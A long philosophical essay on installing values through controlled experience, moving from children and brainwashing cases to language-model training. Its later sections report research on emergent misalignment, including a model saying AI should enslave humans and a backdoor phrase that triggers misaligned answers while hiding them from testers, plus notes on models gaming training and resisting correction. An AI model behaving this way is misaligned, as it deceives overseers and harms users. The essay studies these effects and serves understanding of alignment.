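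According to Watson, a person's values are the aims and principles that she would defend, when calm and not deceiving herself, as part of a good life. She draws conclusions about what to do from these values and her beliefs about the facts. Hunger, anger and fear can move her without her reaching such a conclusion, and so can her upbringing. Someone raised to think that divorce is always wrong may still recoil from it when he sees no reason to stay married. He may feel guilty and even call divorce wicked, but he doesn't value staying married if he would not defend it on reflection. By this standard, if the jeering only makes the girl shrink from owning up, her classmates have not changed what she values, and hugs alone would not have made her value honesty either.

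But a liking can become part of a value. People value meals partly because they enjoy them, and Watson points out that many would feel they had lost something if they never got hungry and lived on tasteless capsules. So one test of whether an installed liking has become a value is whether the person would mind losing it. Someone who has come to like a shape in a laboratory presumably wouldn't, but a man whose parents trained him to love music might mind a great deal.

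An agent's endorsement can also depend on when she is asked. Watson notes that a desire can colour someone's judgement while it lasts, so that she calls a thing good only while she wants it. A controller who asks the agent for her opinion straight after training may therefore get an endorsement that she would withdraw the next morning.

### Trembling on the glass

In 2008 the philosopher Tamar Gendler proposed the word "alief" for reactions that conflict with what a person believes. Her best-known example is the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe it is safe, or they would not step onto it, but many tremble. On Gendler's account, an alief combines a way of seeing the situation, a feeling and an impulse to act, roughly "high up, frightening, get back". Habit and association link the three, and believing that the glass will hold doesn't remove them. Gendler also discussed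 an experiment in which people were reluctant to eat sugar from a bottle they had labelled as cyanide themselves.

The girl's wince in the classroom looks like an alief of this kind, linking the teacher with dread and keeping quiet. It can stop her from owning up without changing her opinion that she should. Mandelbaum has objected that an alief made only of associations can't explain why people do one particular thing, and that an alief with enough structure to explain this is hard to tell from a belief. If he is right, her wince may contain a thought, such as that owning up is dangerous, and she might stop wincing if she learned that the worst of her classmates had left. On either view, the alief is not a value in Watson's sense, because she wouldn't defend it.

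### Barak's depression

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks valuing involves at least four things. If the girl values honesty, she believes it is good, and she is liable to feel emotions about it, such as shame when she lies. She also thinks the shame is deserved, and when she decides what to say, she counts the fact that a remark would deceive someone as a reason against it. Conditioning could produce the shame, but it is less clear how it could make her think the shame is deserved.

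The four usually occur together, but a person can have some without the others. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, imagine Barak, who has been a devoted partner to Abby for years but then becomes severely depressed. He forgets what she needs, hardly reacts to her good or bad news, and has no energy to settle their quarrels. If anyone asks, he sincerely says that he values the relationship. John Stuart Mill was in a similar position in the winter of 1826, except that he kept working for the cause he no longer enjoyed.

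Jahn and Beck describe two views of such cases. On the surface-account, to value something is to be sufficiently disposed to act, feel and deliberate in the characteristic ways. Barak no longer does this, so he no longer values the relationship. On the layer-account, valuing is a mental state that represents the relationship as valuable and normally causes those ways of acting and feeling. Barak's sincere answer is evidence that he still has this state. Scheffler's list fits either account, because he writes only that valuing "involves" the four things.

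On the surface-account too, someone could argue that Barak still values Abby, because depression merely hides his dispositions, just as packing material keeps a glass from breaking while the glass stays fragile. Jahn and Beck answer that being disposed to care about Abby is different from being disposed to care about her when not depressed, and that Barak has lost the disposition that matters. This answer seems a little too convenient, because if a drug cured him in a week and all his old concern returned, most people would say he had valued her all along, just as the return of an extinguished fear suggests that the rat still had it stored.

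Jahn and Beck don't choose between the accounts. They think the choice depends partly on what we want to use the idea of valuing for. A psychologist may want to explain Barak's behaviour by what is in his mind, while Abby may want to know how he will treat her.

The choice also affects what counts as success for a controller. Suppose a school gets its teachers to agree sincerely that girls are as good at mathematics as boys, but they still overestimate the boys and have to force themselves to praise the girls. (Jahn and Beck discuss a similar teacher.) On the surface-account, the school has changed little besides what the teachers say. On the layer-account, it may have given them a new commitment that competes with an old one. A controller who instead destroys the old feelings and habits may have done no more to the old value than Barak's depression did, and he has put nothing in its place.

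### What Masha asks herself at lunch

Sara Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that a value can survive after a person stops feeling or avowing it. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and sincerely kept the religious law. Masha later became an atheist, and her opinions and feelings are now secular. But when she plans her week, she still sets the Sabbath apart and counts each day from sunset. At lunch she asks whether to have meat or dairy. She might well eat something else if she asked whether to have something spicy instead.

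Aronowitz explains this with an idea from reinforcement learning. Tomorrow could go in more ways than anyone can compare. Before a learner can work out which action is best, it has to sort the possibilities into a manageable number of situations and actions, called a state space. So two people with the same likings and beliefs can choose differently because they have sorted the possibilities differently.

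Another of her characters, Hamza, cares about birds and is buying windows. He compares single-pane with double-pane windows, although he knows a visible coating protects birds better than a second pane. Suppose the yearly bird deaths are as follows, and the shop sells equal numbers of each type.

| | No coating | Visible coating | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single pane | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |
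| Double pane | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 9 | 2.5 | |

Hamza asks for double-pane windows, which he can expect to kill five birds a year. He could have expected coated windows to kill half as many. On the usual view, he fully values birds but has planned badly. Aronowitz thinks that if he regularly sorts his options in ways that ignore birds, he is ambivalent about them.

One could object that the way people sort possibilities merely reflects their values. Aronowitz accepts this for some machines. An engineer who builds a robot to get through hedge mazes decides first what to reward, and then chooses the representation c with the highest

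VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

VOR is the value of the representation, U(π_c) is the expected utility of the best plan the robot can make with it, and C(c) is the penalty for the computation it requires. A robot that trims hedges needs to represent their height, while one that just has to find the exit needs only a floor plan. An observer could guess each robot's job from its representation, but the rewards had already determined the job.

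People don't choose their divisions this way. Some come from language, some from habit, and some apparently from values the person has given up. In a study that Aronowitz cites, French and German speakers watched films and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. The French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which is where French tends to use a new verb. Aronowitz adds that changing one's divisions takes effort and that memories aren't automatically updated when values change, so old divisions can easily remain after a person's values have changed. She concludes that these divisions are part of what a person values. On this view, Masha, who has mostly left her religion, still holds on to it in one respect.

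The film study supports only part of this. It suggests that people don't divide up events only to suit their current aims, but French speakers presumably don't value changes of direction. A habit of sorting looks like a value only if it keeps steering the person towards something, as Masha's question may keep her from eating meat and dairy together. Aronowitz says she found no studies that looked for people's past values in how they now divide up events, so it's unclear how common Masha's condition is.

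If Aronowitz is right, changing what the girl likes and what she says she values may not be enough to replace her honesty. Her classmates might make her dread owning up, and a friend might persuade her to say that loyalty matters more than truth. But she may still plan every awkward conversation by asking what she can say without deceiving anyone, in which case she would often not think of the lie that would protect her friend.

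A controller could also start with the questions. Aronowitz imagines Zaid, who has no interest in birds but spends a lot of time making plans with a brother who loves them. Zaid picks up his brother's way of sorting things, and Aronowitz thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about birds, because it is better for a person's values to fit together. She isn't sure others will agree, and one reason to hesitate is that a boy who learned from his brother to sort people by their parents' wealth would, by the same reasoning, gain some reason to care about that wealth. Aronowitz can reply that the boy could change how he sorts people instead, and that it matters where the habit came from. Still, Zaid's brother has influenced his values without rewarding him or giving him an argument, and Zaid may never notice.

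### Ann and Beth

Even if a controller gives someone a new value, it may not be her own in the sense that makes her autonomous in living by it or responsible for what she does because of it. Philosophers usually discuss this using imaginary cases in which the value has already been installed.

The best-known case comes from the American philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher who has thought about her way of life and approves of it. Beth is just as talented but cares about many other things. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has psychologists find out which values motivate Ann. Brainwashers then secretly give Beth the same values and remove the ones that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, approves of it just as much. Mele counts someone as valuing a thing, at least in a thin sense, if she is motivated towards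 it and believes it is good. Beth meets both conditions, so she values her work.

The story is no evidence that anyone could do this by controlling experience. The brainwashers erase Beth's competing values directly, whereas new experiences tend to leave old learning in place. A real Beth would probably be more like Masha, still dividing her week between work and her friends. This difference matters because, as Watson observed, people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of other values they hold. The Beth in the story has lost the values that could have led her to object to the new ones.

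Many philosophers think Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. On a historical view, the difference lies in how they came by their values. In Mele's version, the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes these as including the capacities to assess, endorse and sustain one's values. It also matters to Mele whether Beth can get rid of the new values. He calls a value unsheddable over a period if the agent can neither eradicate it nor weaken it much in that time. If Beth could drop her devotion to work next month but thinks it over and keeps it, it is easier to believe she has made it her own.

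Autonomy can be partial. According to *Beyond History*, Mele distinguishes being autonomous in developing an attitude, in continuing to hold it, and in how it influences one's behaviour. Beth was not autonomous in developing her devotion to work, but she might become autonomous in continuing to hold it.

On a structural view, only Beth's present psychology matters. Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, argued that people differ from other animals in wanting some of their desires, and not others, to move them. In one of his examples, a drug addict hates his craving and wants his desire to abstain to move him instead. When he gives in, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own made him take the drug. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same craving but doesn't care which of his desires moves him. Beth resembles neither,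 since she wants her devotion to work to move her, and it does. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, reports Frankfurt's view that even someone whose mind a manipulator has invasively altered is responsible for what she does if she has the right attitudes towards the desires that move her.

Watson objected that a desire about a desire is just another desire. If Beth's wish to work doesn't automatically count as her own value, neither does her wish to be moved by it, and adding a further desire about that wish doesn't help. Frankfurt's 1971 paper had anticipated this difficulty and argued that a decisive commitment ends the series of higher-order desires, but Watson found this arbitrary. The objection is especially hard to answer when there is a manipulator, since anyone who can install a desire can presumably install its endorsement too.

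Talbert defends Beth's responsibility without relying on levels of desire. He uses another version of the story, in which the manipulators give Beth the values of the murderer Charles Manson. P. F. Strawson had described resentment as a reaction to the good or ill will others show us. Talbert argues that if this Beth injures someone out of malice, she shows real ill will, because she treats her wish to hurt as a good enough reason to do it. Her victim can see this without knowing how she came to weigh reasons that way. On historical views, two people with identical minds could do the same thing for the same reasons, and only one of them would be responsible.

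Talbert's argument is fairly persuasive about resentment, although he admits that Strawson might not have accepted it, since Strawson thought people may suspend blame for someone with a peculiarly unfortunate upbringing. But it doesn't show that Beth is autonomous, because her victim can have grounds to resent her even though she has grounds to complain that somebody took over her life.

### Nobody consents to an upbringing

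The girl's parents gave her values without asking her, as nearly all parents do. If this alone made a value someone else's, almost nobody would have values of their own.

| Person | Historical view like Mele's | Frankfurt's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The girl at three, who likes owning up | Her parents had few capacities to bypass | Not yet her own, because she has no desires about her desires |
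| The girl at twenty, who has questioned her honesty and approves of it | Her own | Her own |
| A man whose sect punished every question, and who approves of its values | Probably not his own | His own |
| Beth | Not her own | Her own |

The historical view has difficulty distinguishing the three-year-old's parents from a controller with bad aims. She can't yet assess her values, so her parents' hugs don't bypass any ability to do so. But a controller who started at her birth and meant to make her love deceit wouldn't bypass that ability either, so the objection to Beth's brainwashers wouldn't apply to him.

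A historical theorist could require people to have helped shape their own values. This would rule out the values the controller instilled early on, but also those the parents instilled. The girl's first contributions to her own character would also have to draw on values she had not helped to shape. It is better to ask how the upbringing affected her later ability to question it. The parents gave her explanations she could test, while the sect punished its children for asking questions. Susan Wolf makes a similar point about responsibility with her example of JoJo, who was raised by a vicious dictator. She thinks his upbringing left him unable to recognise that his cruelty is wrong, and that this inability excuses him.

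On Frankfurt's view, the sect's methods, if they work, don't stop the resulting values from being the person's own. A controller could even aim for endorsement, since someone who approves of her values will help to maintain them. Many people will find this hard to accept, but Frankfurt's view does explain how the girl's honesty could become her own long after her parents taught it to her.

If the girl discovers at twenty that her parents planned both the hugs and the explanations, she can go back over the explanations and find that it is still hard to make plans with someone whose word is unreliable. If the dean confessed to Beth, she could find good reasons for hard work too, but she would be weighing them with the values he had given her, and she might thank him. The girl would also be using values her parents gave her, but by then she would have others from friends, teachers and books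 that her parents had not chosen. Someone who had controlled everything she experienced would have chosen those influences too.

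## Artificial neural networks as agents whose training is controlled

Nobody has ever controlled everything a person experiences, but the developers of large language models come close to doing so with their systems. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are artificial neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the network predicts each next word or part of a word in an enormous quantity of text, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to make its predictions more accurate. Developers then fine-tune the network to behave as they want, for instance to answer questions politely.

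Developers choose the text a network is trained on and decide what counts as a good answer. They can also copy a network and give each copy a different history, which nobody can do with a child. Their control is incomplete, since no one has read more than a small fraction of the pre-training text, but it is extensive enough that philosophers have asked which account of thought fits these systems.

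Philosophers disagree about whether language models value anything. Here, a model's values are what its answers and actions consistently favour, a weaker sense of the word than Watson's or Scheffler's. A model that can represent its own training may respond to it strategically, so good conduct in training is not always evidence that the training has worked.

### If language models think, do they only associate?

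The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued that language models don't think because thinkers mostly reason correctly and these models don't. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that someone who reasons badly is still thinking, and that a mind might think without reasoning at all, by moving from thought to thought purely by association. They argue that if language models have mental states about the world and move between them, they probably do so by association alone, but they don't claim that the models have minds.

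Gottlieb and colleagues' argument has two premises. The first is their test for associations: a transition is probably associative if only extinction or counterconditioning, and not reasons, can directly change it. The second is that only extinction and counterconditioning can directly change the transitions in language models. They defend the second premise by going through four ways of changing what a model does.

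Developers can continue a model's pre-training. For example, a model that has learned only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will always continue "sleep" with "furiously". If its developers then train it on the whole of Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", it will gradually switch to "peacefully". Gottlieb and colleagues class this as extinction, because the model is repeatedly trained on "sleep" without "furiously" after it.

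A small calculation shows how much this resembles conditioning. Suppose each possible next word has its own score s, and that a word's probability p is e^s divided by the sum of e^s for all the words. When the next word arrives, the standard training rule changes each score by

Δs = η(y − p)

where η is a learning rate and y is 1 for the word that came and 0 for the others. As in the Rescorla-Wagner equation, the change is a learning rate times a prediction error. If η is 1 and the model reads "sleep peacefully" twice, its probabilities change like this.

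| | "furiously" | "peacefully" | Any other word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After one example | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| After two examples | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

In Pavlov's extinction nothing follows the bell, whereas here a new word replaces the old one, which is more like a bell that used to bring meat and now brings bread. The difference doesn't affect the argument, since both are associative learning. But a real network calculates all its scores from the same weights instead of keeping a separate score for each pair of words, so an adjustment that improves one answer can change its answers about something quite different.

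Developers can also fine-tune the model on human ratings. Suppose it has learned the phrase "that's a stupid question" from internet forums. Human raters, or more often a second network trained to imitate their judgements, give such answers low ratings, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the model stops producing them. Gottlieb and colleagues class this as counterconditioning, because the low rating attaches a negative valence to the old response. A valence here is whatever encourages or discourages a behaviour, so they don't assume that the model feels anything.

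A third method is to change a setting such as temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely word. Gottlieb and colleagues say changing the temperature doesn't directly change any particular transition. They compare it to wiring someone's brain so that she thinks of food whenever she tries to solve an equation, from which we would learn nothing about how she solved equations before.

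Conversation is the hardest case for Gottlieb and colleagues. If a user shows a model that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, it can answer that 4 goes with 9, as if it had worked out the rule y = 2x + 1. They admit that this doesn't look much like associative learning. But they argue that someone can act on a reason only if she believes it, and that any beliefs a model has are stored in its weights, which don't change during a conversation. They conclude that nothing a user types can become one of the model's beliefs, or a reason it acts on in changing its answer.

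### Training on reasons

Suppose developers continue a model's pre-training on ten thousand essays explaining why one ought not to deceive people. Gottlieb and colleagues would have to call this extinction too, because the model is still being trained to predict the next word. But the parents' explanations of honesty also changed the connections between the girl's brain cells, and a biologist who called those explanations conditioning for that reason would have to call every change of mind conditioning.

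Gottlieb and colleagues accept that every neural network has associative machinery and that this does not settle how it thinks. They should be equally cautious in classifying its training. Whether the essays work as reasons depends on whether their arguments make a difference. One could test this by giving two copies of a network essays that praise honesty equally often, one set with good arguments and the other with bad ones, and giving a third copy examples of honest answers without arguments. If the good arguments changed the network's behavior most, especially in situations that none of the texts mentioned, it would be hard to call the training mere extinction.

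A 2023 experiment by Lukas Berglund and colleagues comes fairly close to comparing training on a principle with training on examples. They fine-tuned networks on descriptions of fictional chatbots, without showing how the chatbots talked. One description was that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. When they later asked a network to reply as Pangolin, it could answer in German. So training on a statement can change what a network does without examples of the behaviour.

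An associationist could explain this with two links, one from the name to the word "German" and one from that word to German text. The method worked only when the training included many rewordings of each description, which supports this explanation. A person can usually act on such a description after reading it once.

### A belief that lasts as long as a conversation

It is also doubtful that a belief has to be stored in the weights. Some people with severe amnesia can't form lasting memories but can follow a conversation for a few minutes. If one of them is about to go out, hears that the shop is closed and takes off his coat, he has responded to a reason, even though he will soon forget it. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count momentary judgements as thoughts. A language model's counterpart to such a judgement would be in the temporary activity that the network computes from the conversation.

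They could reply that a transition has changed only if the change lasts, but the test would then measure memory as well as responsiveness to reasons. Some chatbots also keep notes on a user and read them at the start of later conversations, so a remark can affect their answers for months without changing the weights.

Gottlieb and colleagues also consider a weaker standard, on which a remark changes a model rationally if it directs the model's attention in the right way. They reject it because attention can be rationally criticized only when an inference guides it, so we would already have to know whether the model makes inferences. This objection is fair, but it is also a problem for their own premise. If nobody can classify conversation without first knowing whether models infer, nobody can use conversation to show that reasons don't change models.

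Gottlieb and colleagues have some independent evidence from studies in which networks of this type combined ideas less systematically than people do, though developers have since replaced the systems tested. They also point out that even a mind with fully structured thoughts might move between them by association. Finding structure inside a network would therefore refute them only if that structure affected what the network did next.

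### What associative training produces

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild accepts that language models learn in a largely associative way but denies that this makes them associative thinkers. In *The New Associationism* (2026), he argues that the main successes of recent AI depend on one method. The system guesses, a rule compares the guess with a target, and the weights change slightly to reduce the error. The target is the next word for a language model and the random noise that developers have added to a picture for an image generator. For a chess program, it can be the program's own estimate of its position a little later in the game, as in temporal-difference learning. Rothschild thinks these systems partly vindicate Thorndike and Skinner, who hoped to explain all learning by one or two gradual processes.

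But he distinguishes the slow weight changes during training from what the trained network does with a new problem. He writes that what associative training produces "is not itself associationist". A model that works through a long problem step by step seems to him to be doing something much more like reasoning than conditioning.

Gottlieb and colleagues could object that a process can look like reasoning, or even contain something like it, without the thinker reasoning. The human visual system computes an object's shape from ambiguous light, yet few people would say that a person makes inferences whenever they see. Both sides could be partly right, because Rothschild is writing about the computations inside a system, while Gottlieb and colleagues are writing about the thoughts, if any, of the system as a whole.

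A neural network can change how it stores what it has learned even when the training method and data stay the same. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a much smaller network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. They trained it on about 30 per cent of the possible sums. At first it memorised these and got nearly all the others wrong. With further training on the same sums, it learned to solve the others too. They found that it had gone from a list of answers to a general procedure, which treated each number as a rotation around a circle and combined the rotations. This procedure works for any pair of numbers.

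Training can also change how a network learns, as it did with Lake and Baroni's network. A similar effect may partly explain why a language model can learn y = 2x + 1 from three examples without any change in its weights.

When developers have rewarded a model for a million honest answers, they can't tell from this whether it has a million links between kinds of question and kinds of reply or a general principle against deception, because both would earn the same rewards in training. To find out, they would have to examine the network or test it on cases unlike any in its training. The same goes for the girl and her parents' hugs.

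Rothschild also doubts that association explains everything these systems can do. Developers build a good deal of structure into a network before training, for instance by making it process every small patch of an image in the same way. He notes that networks given plenty of observations of moving bodies still don't recover Newton's laws.

### Small lessons with large effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws not disclosed to the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave answers hostile or harmful to people about 20 per cent of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never gave such answers. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and other teams have since found it in several families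 of models.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise when the code was secure, or when the user had asked for the same insecure code for an educational purpose, such as teaching a class on security. The stated reason for an action had changed what the network learned from it. This recalls Mann and Ferguson's story of the burning houses.

An associationist has a good answer, though. When a prompt requests insecure code, the network already assigns insecure code a high probability, so its prediction error is small and its weights change little. Without the request, the flaws are less predictable, so the error is larger and the weights change more. On this explanation, the request works like the established signal in Kamin's blocking experiments, and the network needn't understand it as an excuse.

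Training data can have broad effects without being harmful. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on 200 questions about economics. One copy learned right-leaning answers, another left-leaning answers and a third balanced ones. All the answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose. To measure how far each copy had moved on other topics, the researchers took the average political score of its answers and subtracted the original model's average.

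The right-leaning copy moved to the right on most topics, including criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning copy moved to the left. Both shifted less on everyday matters such as food and holidays, and hardly at all on questions like whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Their scores on school mathematics problems changed by at most one percentage point. A network trained only on musical taste also shifted politically. Its 100 training answers came from an imaginary conservative, working-class American who liked country music.

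Some of the answers became extreme. Graham and colleagues had another copy of GPT-4.1 rate the extremity of answers to 85 prompts about hard-right views and 85 about hard-left ones, on a scale from 0 (no extreme content) to 1.

| Model | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
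| Pseudoscientific advice on food safety | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Many of these prompts pushed the model towards extreme content. When the researchers just asked for its views on various groups of people, 28 per cent of the right-leaning copy's answers were extreme, compared with none of the original model's. A language model did the judging, which is a weakness, but a multiple-choice test that needed no judge showed the same pattern of political shifts.

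*Re-Emergent Misalignment* treats the effect of insecure code as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. Erosion alone would not explain why the same economics questions moved one copy to the right and the other to the left. Graham and colleagues propose that the network infers what sort of person would write the answers and then answers other questions as that person would. But both copies also became more extreme on both sets of prompts, so some general restraint may have weakened as well. (The judge rated how extreme an answer was, not its direction, so the right-leaning copy may have given extreme right-wing answers to left-wing prompts.)

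"Infers" may be too strong a word. Right-wing economics and right-wing views on crime often appear in the same writers' work, so a network trained on their writing could simply have linked the two. Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples in the original model's instructions, without changing its weights. Its answers on other topics shifted in the same direction, but less than after fine-tuning. This suggests the connections already existed and fine-tuning strengthened them. It doesn't show whether they are mere associations or something closer to a thought about the author.

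Two hundred examples can shift a model's answers on subjects that none of them mentions, which is encouraging for a controller, but the developers may not have wanted those shifts. This is the problem of coextensive properties again. The answers on economics had a topic, a political slant, a tone and an implied author, and the training did not specify which of these the network should copy. Tone mattered a good deal. When the researchers rewrote the economics answers in the usual friendly style of a chatbot, the shifts were smaller. When they rewrote accurate advice on food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine, the resulting model was less willing to contradict people with dangerous delusions. Its score for contradicting them was 0.58, against 0.74 for the original.

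### Whether the earlier training survives

Neural networks seem to lose earlier learning more easily than Bouton's rats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "catastrophic forgetting", in which new associations overwrite old ones in simpler networks. Graham and colleagues cite several studies in which nearly any fine-tuning, even on harmless data, weakened a model's earlier safety training.

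But fine-tuning doesn't erase the effects of earlier training, so developers, too, need to know what their model has already learned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why narrow fine-tuning makes a model answer some questions much worse than others. They found that the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well it would behave on that question afterwards, even when they took that activity from the model after pre-training alone.

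*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) provides a more direct test. The researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B that went with honesty. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, which raised its share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on a test of honesty under pressure from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. When they added the original model's honesty pattern to the fine-tuned model's activity as it answered, misaligned answers fell to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on the method, and the honesty score rose to 79.4 or 74.6 per cent.

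The old pattern still worked, so the fine-tuning had changed the network's representation of honesty little, if at all. This is weaker evidence that the old disposition survived. The steered model scored well above the original on honesty, so the researchers were probably pushing it towards honesty and not just uncovering what was left. They also had to intervene inside the network, as Redondo and Tonegawa used light to intervene in the brains of mice.

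Betley and colleagues found a result closer to Bouton's. They trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions when the phrase was present and behaved normally when it was absent. Someone who tested the model without knowing the phrase would have concluded that its old values were intact, just as someone who saw the girl only at her grandmother's table would think the jeering had not affected her.

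### Attaching value to a concept

Developers might try to install a value directly instead of shaping a network's answers and hoping that the right value develops. In 2023, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI, described how this might work in a system that learns as he thinks the brain does. One part of this model-based learner would build up concepts and use them to imagine plans, and another would give each thought a valence, which determines whether the system acts on it.

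Byrnes starts with a human example. Suppose someone you admire enormously tells you that the moon is wonderful, and from then on the thought of the moon delights you. Nobody has given you an argument, and it is hard to say what it would mean for the moon to be good. You may now collect moon posters, dream of going there and be horrified by a plan to blow it up. The new valence spreads to these thoughts because the moon is part of each of them.

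Developers would first let an artificial learner acquire the concept of human flourishing from language and videos. They would then find the internal activity that corresponds to the concept, set its valence very high, and perhaps set everything else to zero. As a simplification, Byrnes treats the valence of a complex thought as a weighted average of the valences of its parts. If flourishing has a valence of 100, everything else has 0, and flourishing makes up a fifth of the thought of building a clinic, that thought has a valence of 20. The thought of painting a fence has a valence of 0. So does the thought of the system recharging its own battery, unless the system thinks of recharging as a step towards building the clinic.

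Averaging runs into the problem of predication. The thought that human flourishing will end also contains the concept of flourishing, so it should get a positive valence too. Byrnes suggests that the system would imagine the end of flourishing in two steps, with flourishing present in the first and absent in the second. If the valence of such a thought depends on the change between the steps, it is 0 − 100 = −100. He isn't certain of the details. Even if this works for losses, it is less clear what valence the system would give to the thought that people used to flourish, or that they would flourish if someone else were in charge.

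Finding the right concept is also difficult. If developers look for the activity that occurs when someone in a video says "human flourishing", they may find the concept of a person saying those words. They would need to check when the activity occurs and what it is connected to. They would also have to act after the system has learned the concept but before it can resist them.

Byrnes thinks the system wouldn't cheat by making itself believe that everyone is flourishing. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't try to convince himself that the moon is a paper circle on his ceiling, since by his present values that plan does nothing for the moon. One critic replied that this protects bad values as well as good ones. Someone who already thinks the moon is the paper circle will protect the paper and judge any proposal to correct him by that mistaken standard. A system with a crude idea of flourishing,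 perhaps one that can't tell a happy smile from a forced one, might resist improvement in the same way.

The means may also start to compete with the end. No real system could work out every small step from one final value, so Byrnes would let useful habits and subgoals acquire some valence of their own. The system might later decide it cares more about these than about flourishing, like Mill's miser with his money. Byrnes hopes flourishing will keep a much higher valence than any of the means, but doesn't claim to know that it will.

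Even a well-chosen concept may become ambiguous as the system learns more. "Human flourishing" covers health, freedom, pleasure and much else, which go together reasonably well in familiar circumstances. If technology made it possible to greatly increase one at the expense of another, or to alter people until it was unclear whether they were still human, the system would have to decide which part of the concept mattered, and the developers would have no control over that decision. Byrnes calls the plan mediocre and says he can't predict whether it would turn out well.

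His proposal doesn't fit either account of values neatly. The system gets its value as a bare valence, without any reason, but the valence belongs to a concept that the system can combine with others and use in planning. Experience supplies the concept, and the developers then set the value by hand, much as Beth's brainwashers did, so the proposal is also not really an example of controlling experience.

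### From networks back to people

Little of this applies directly to the girl. Rothschild notes that language models learn from vastly more data than any person encounters, by an algorithm with no known counterpart in the brain, and that they fail in ways people don't. A network also starts with random weights and no appetites, whereas a newborn child already likes some things and dislikes others and, if she is like Garcia's rats, connects some events more readily than others.

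Fine-tuning on a few answers by a new author may change a language model so broadly because the model spent its pre-training predicting what all kinds of people would write next. By contrast, a girl who memorised 200 right-leaning answers for an economics exam would probably keep her old opinions about the police. She might even dislike the answers, and she could repeat them for a good mark without agreeing with them.

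Developers can also stop a network from learning at any time. Its weights then stay the same, however many people argue with it, unless someone trains it again. The girl's parents cannot do this, and she keeps learning from everyone she talks to, including people who tell her that her parents were wrong.
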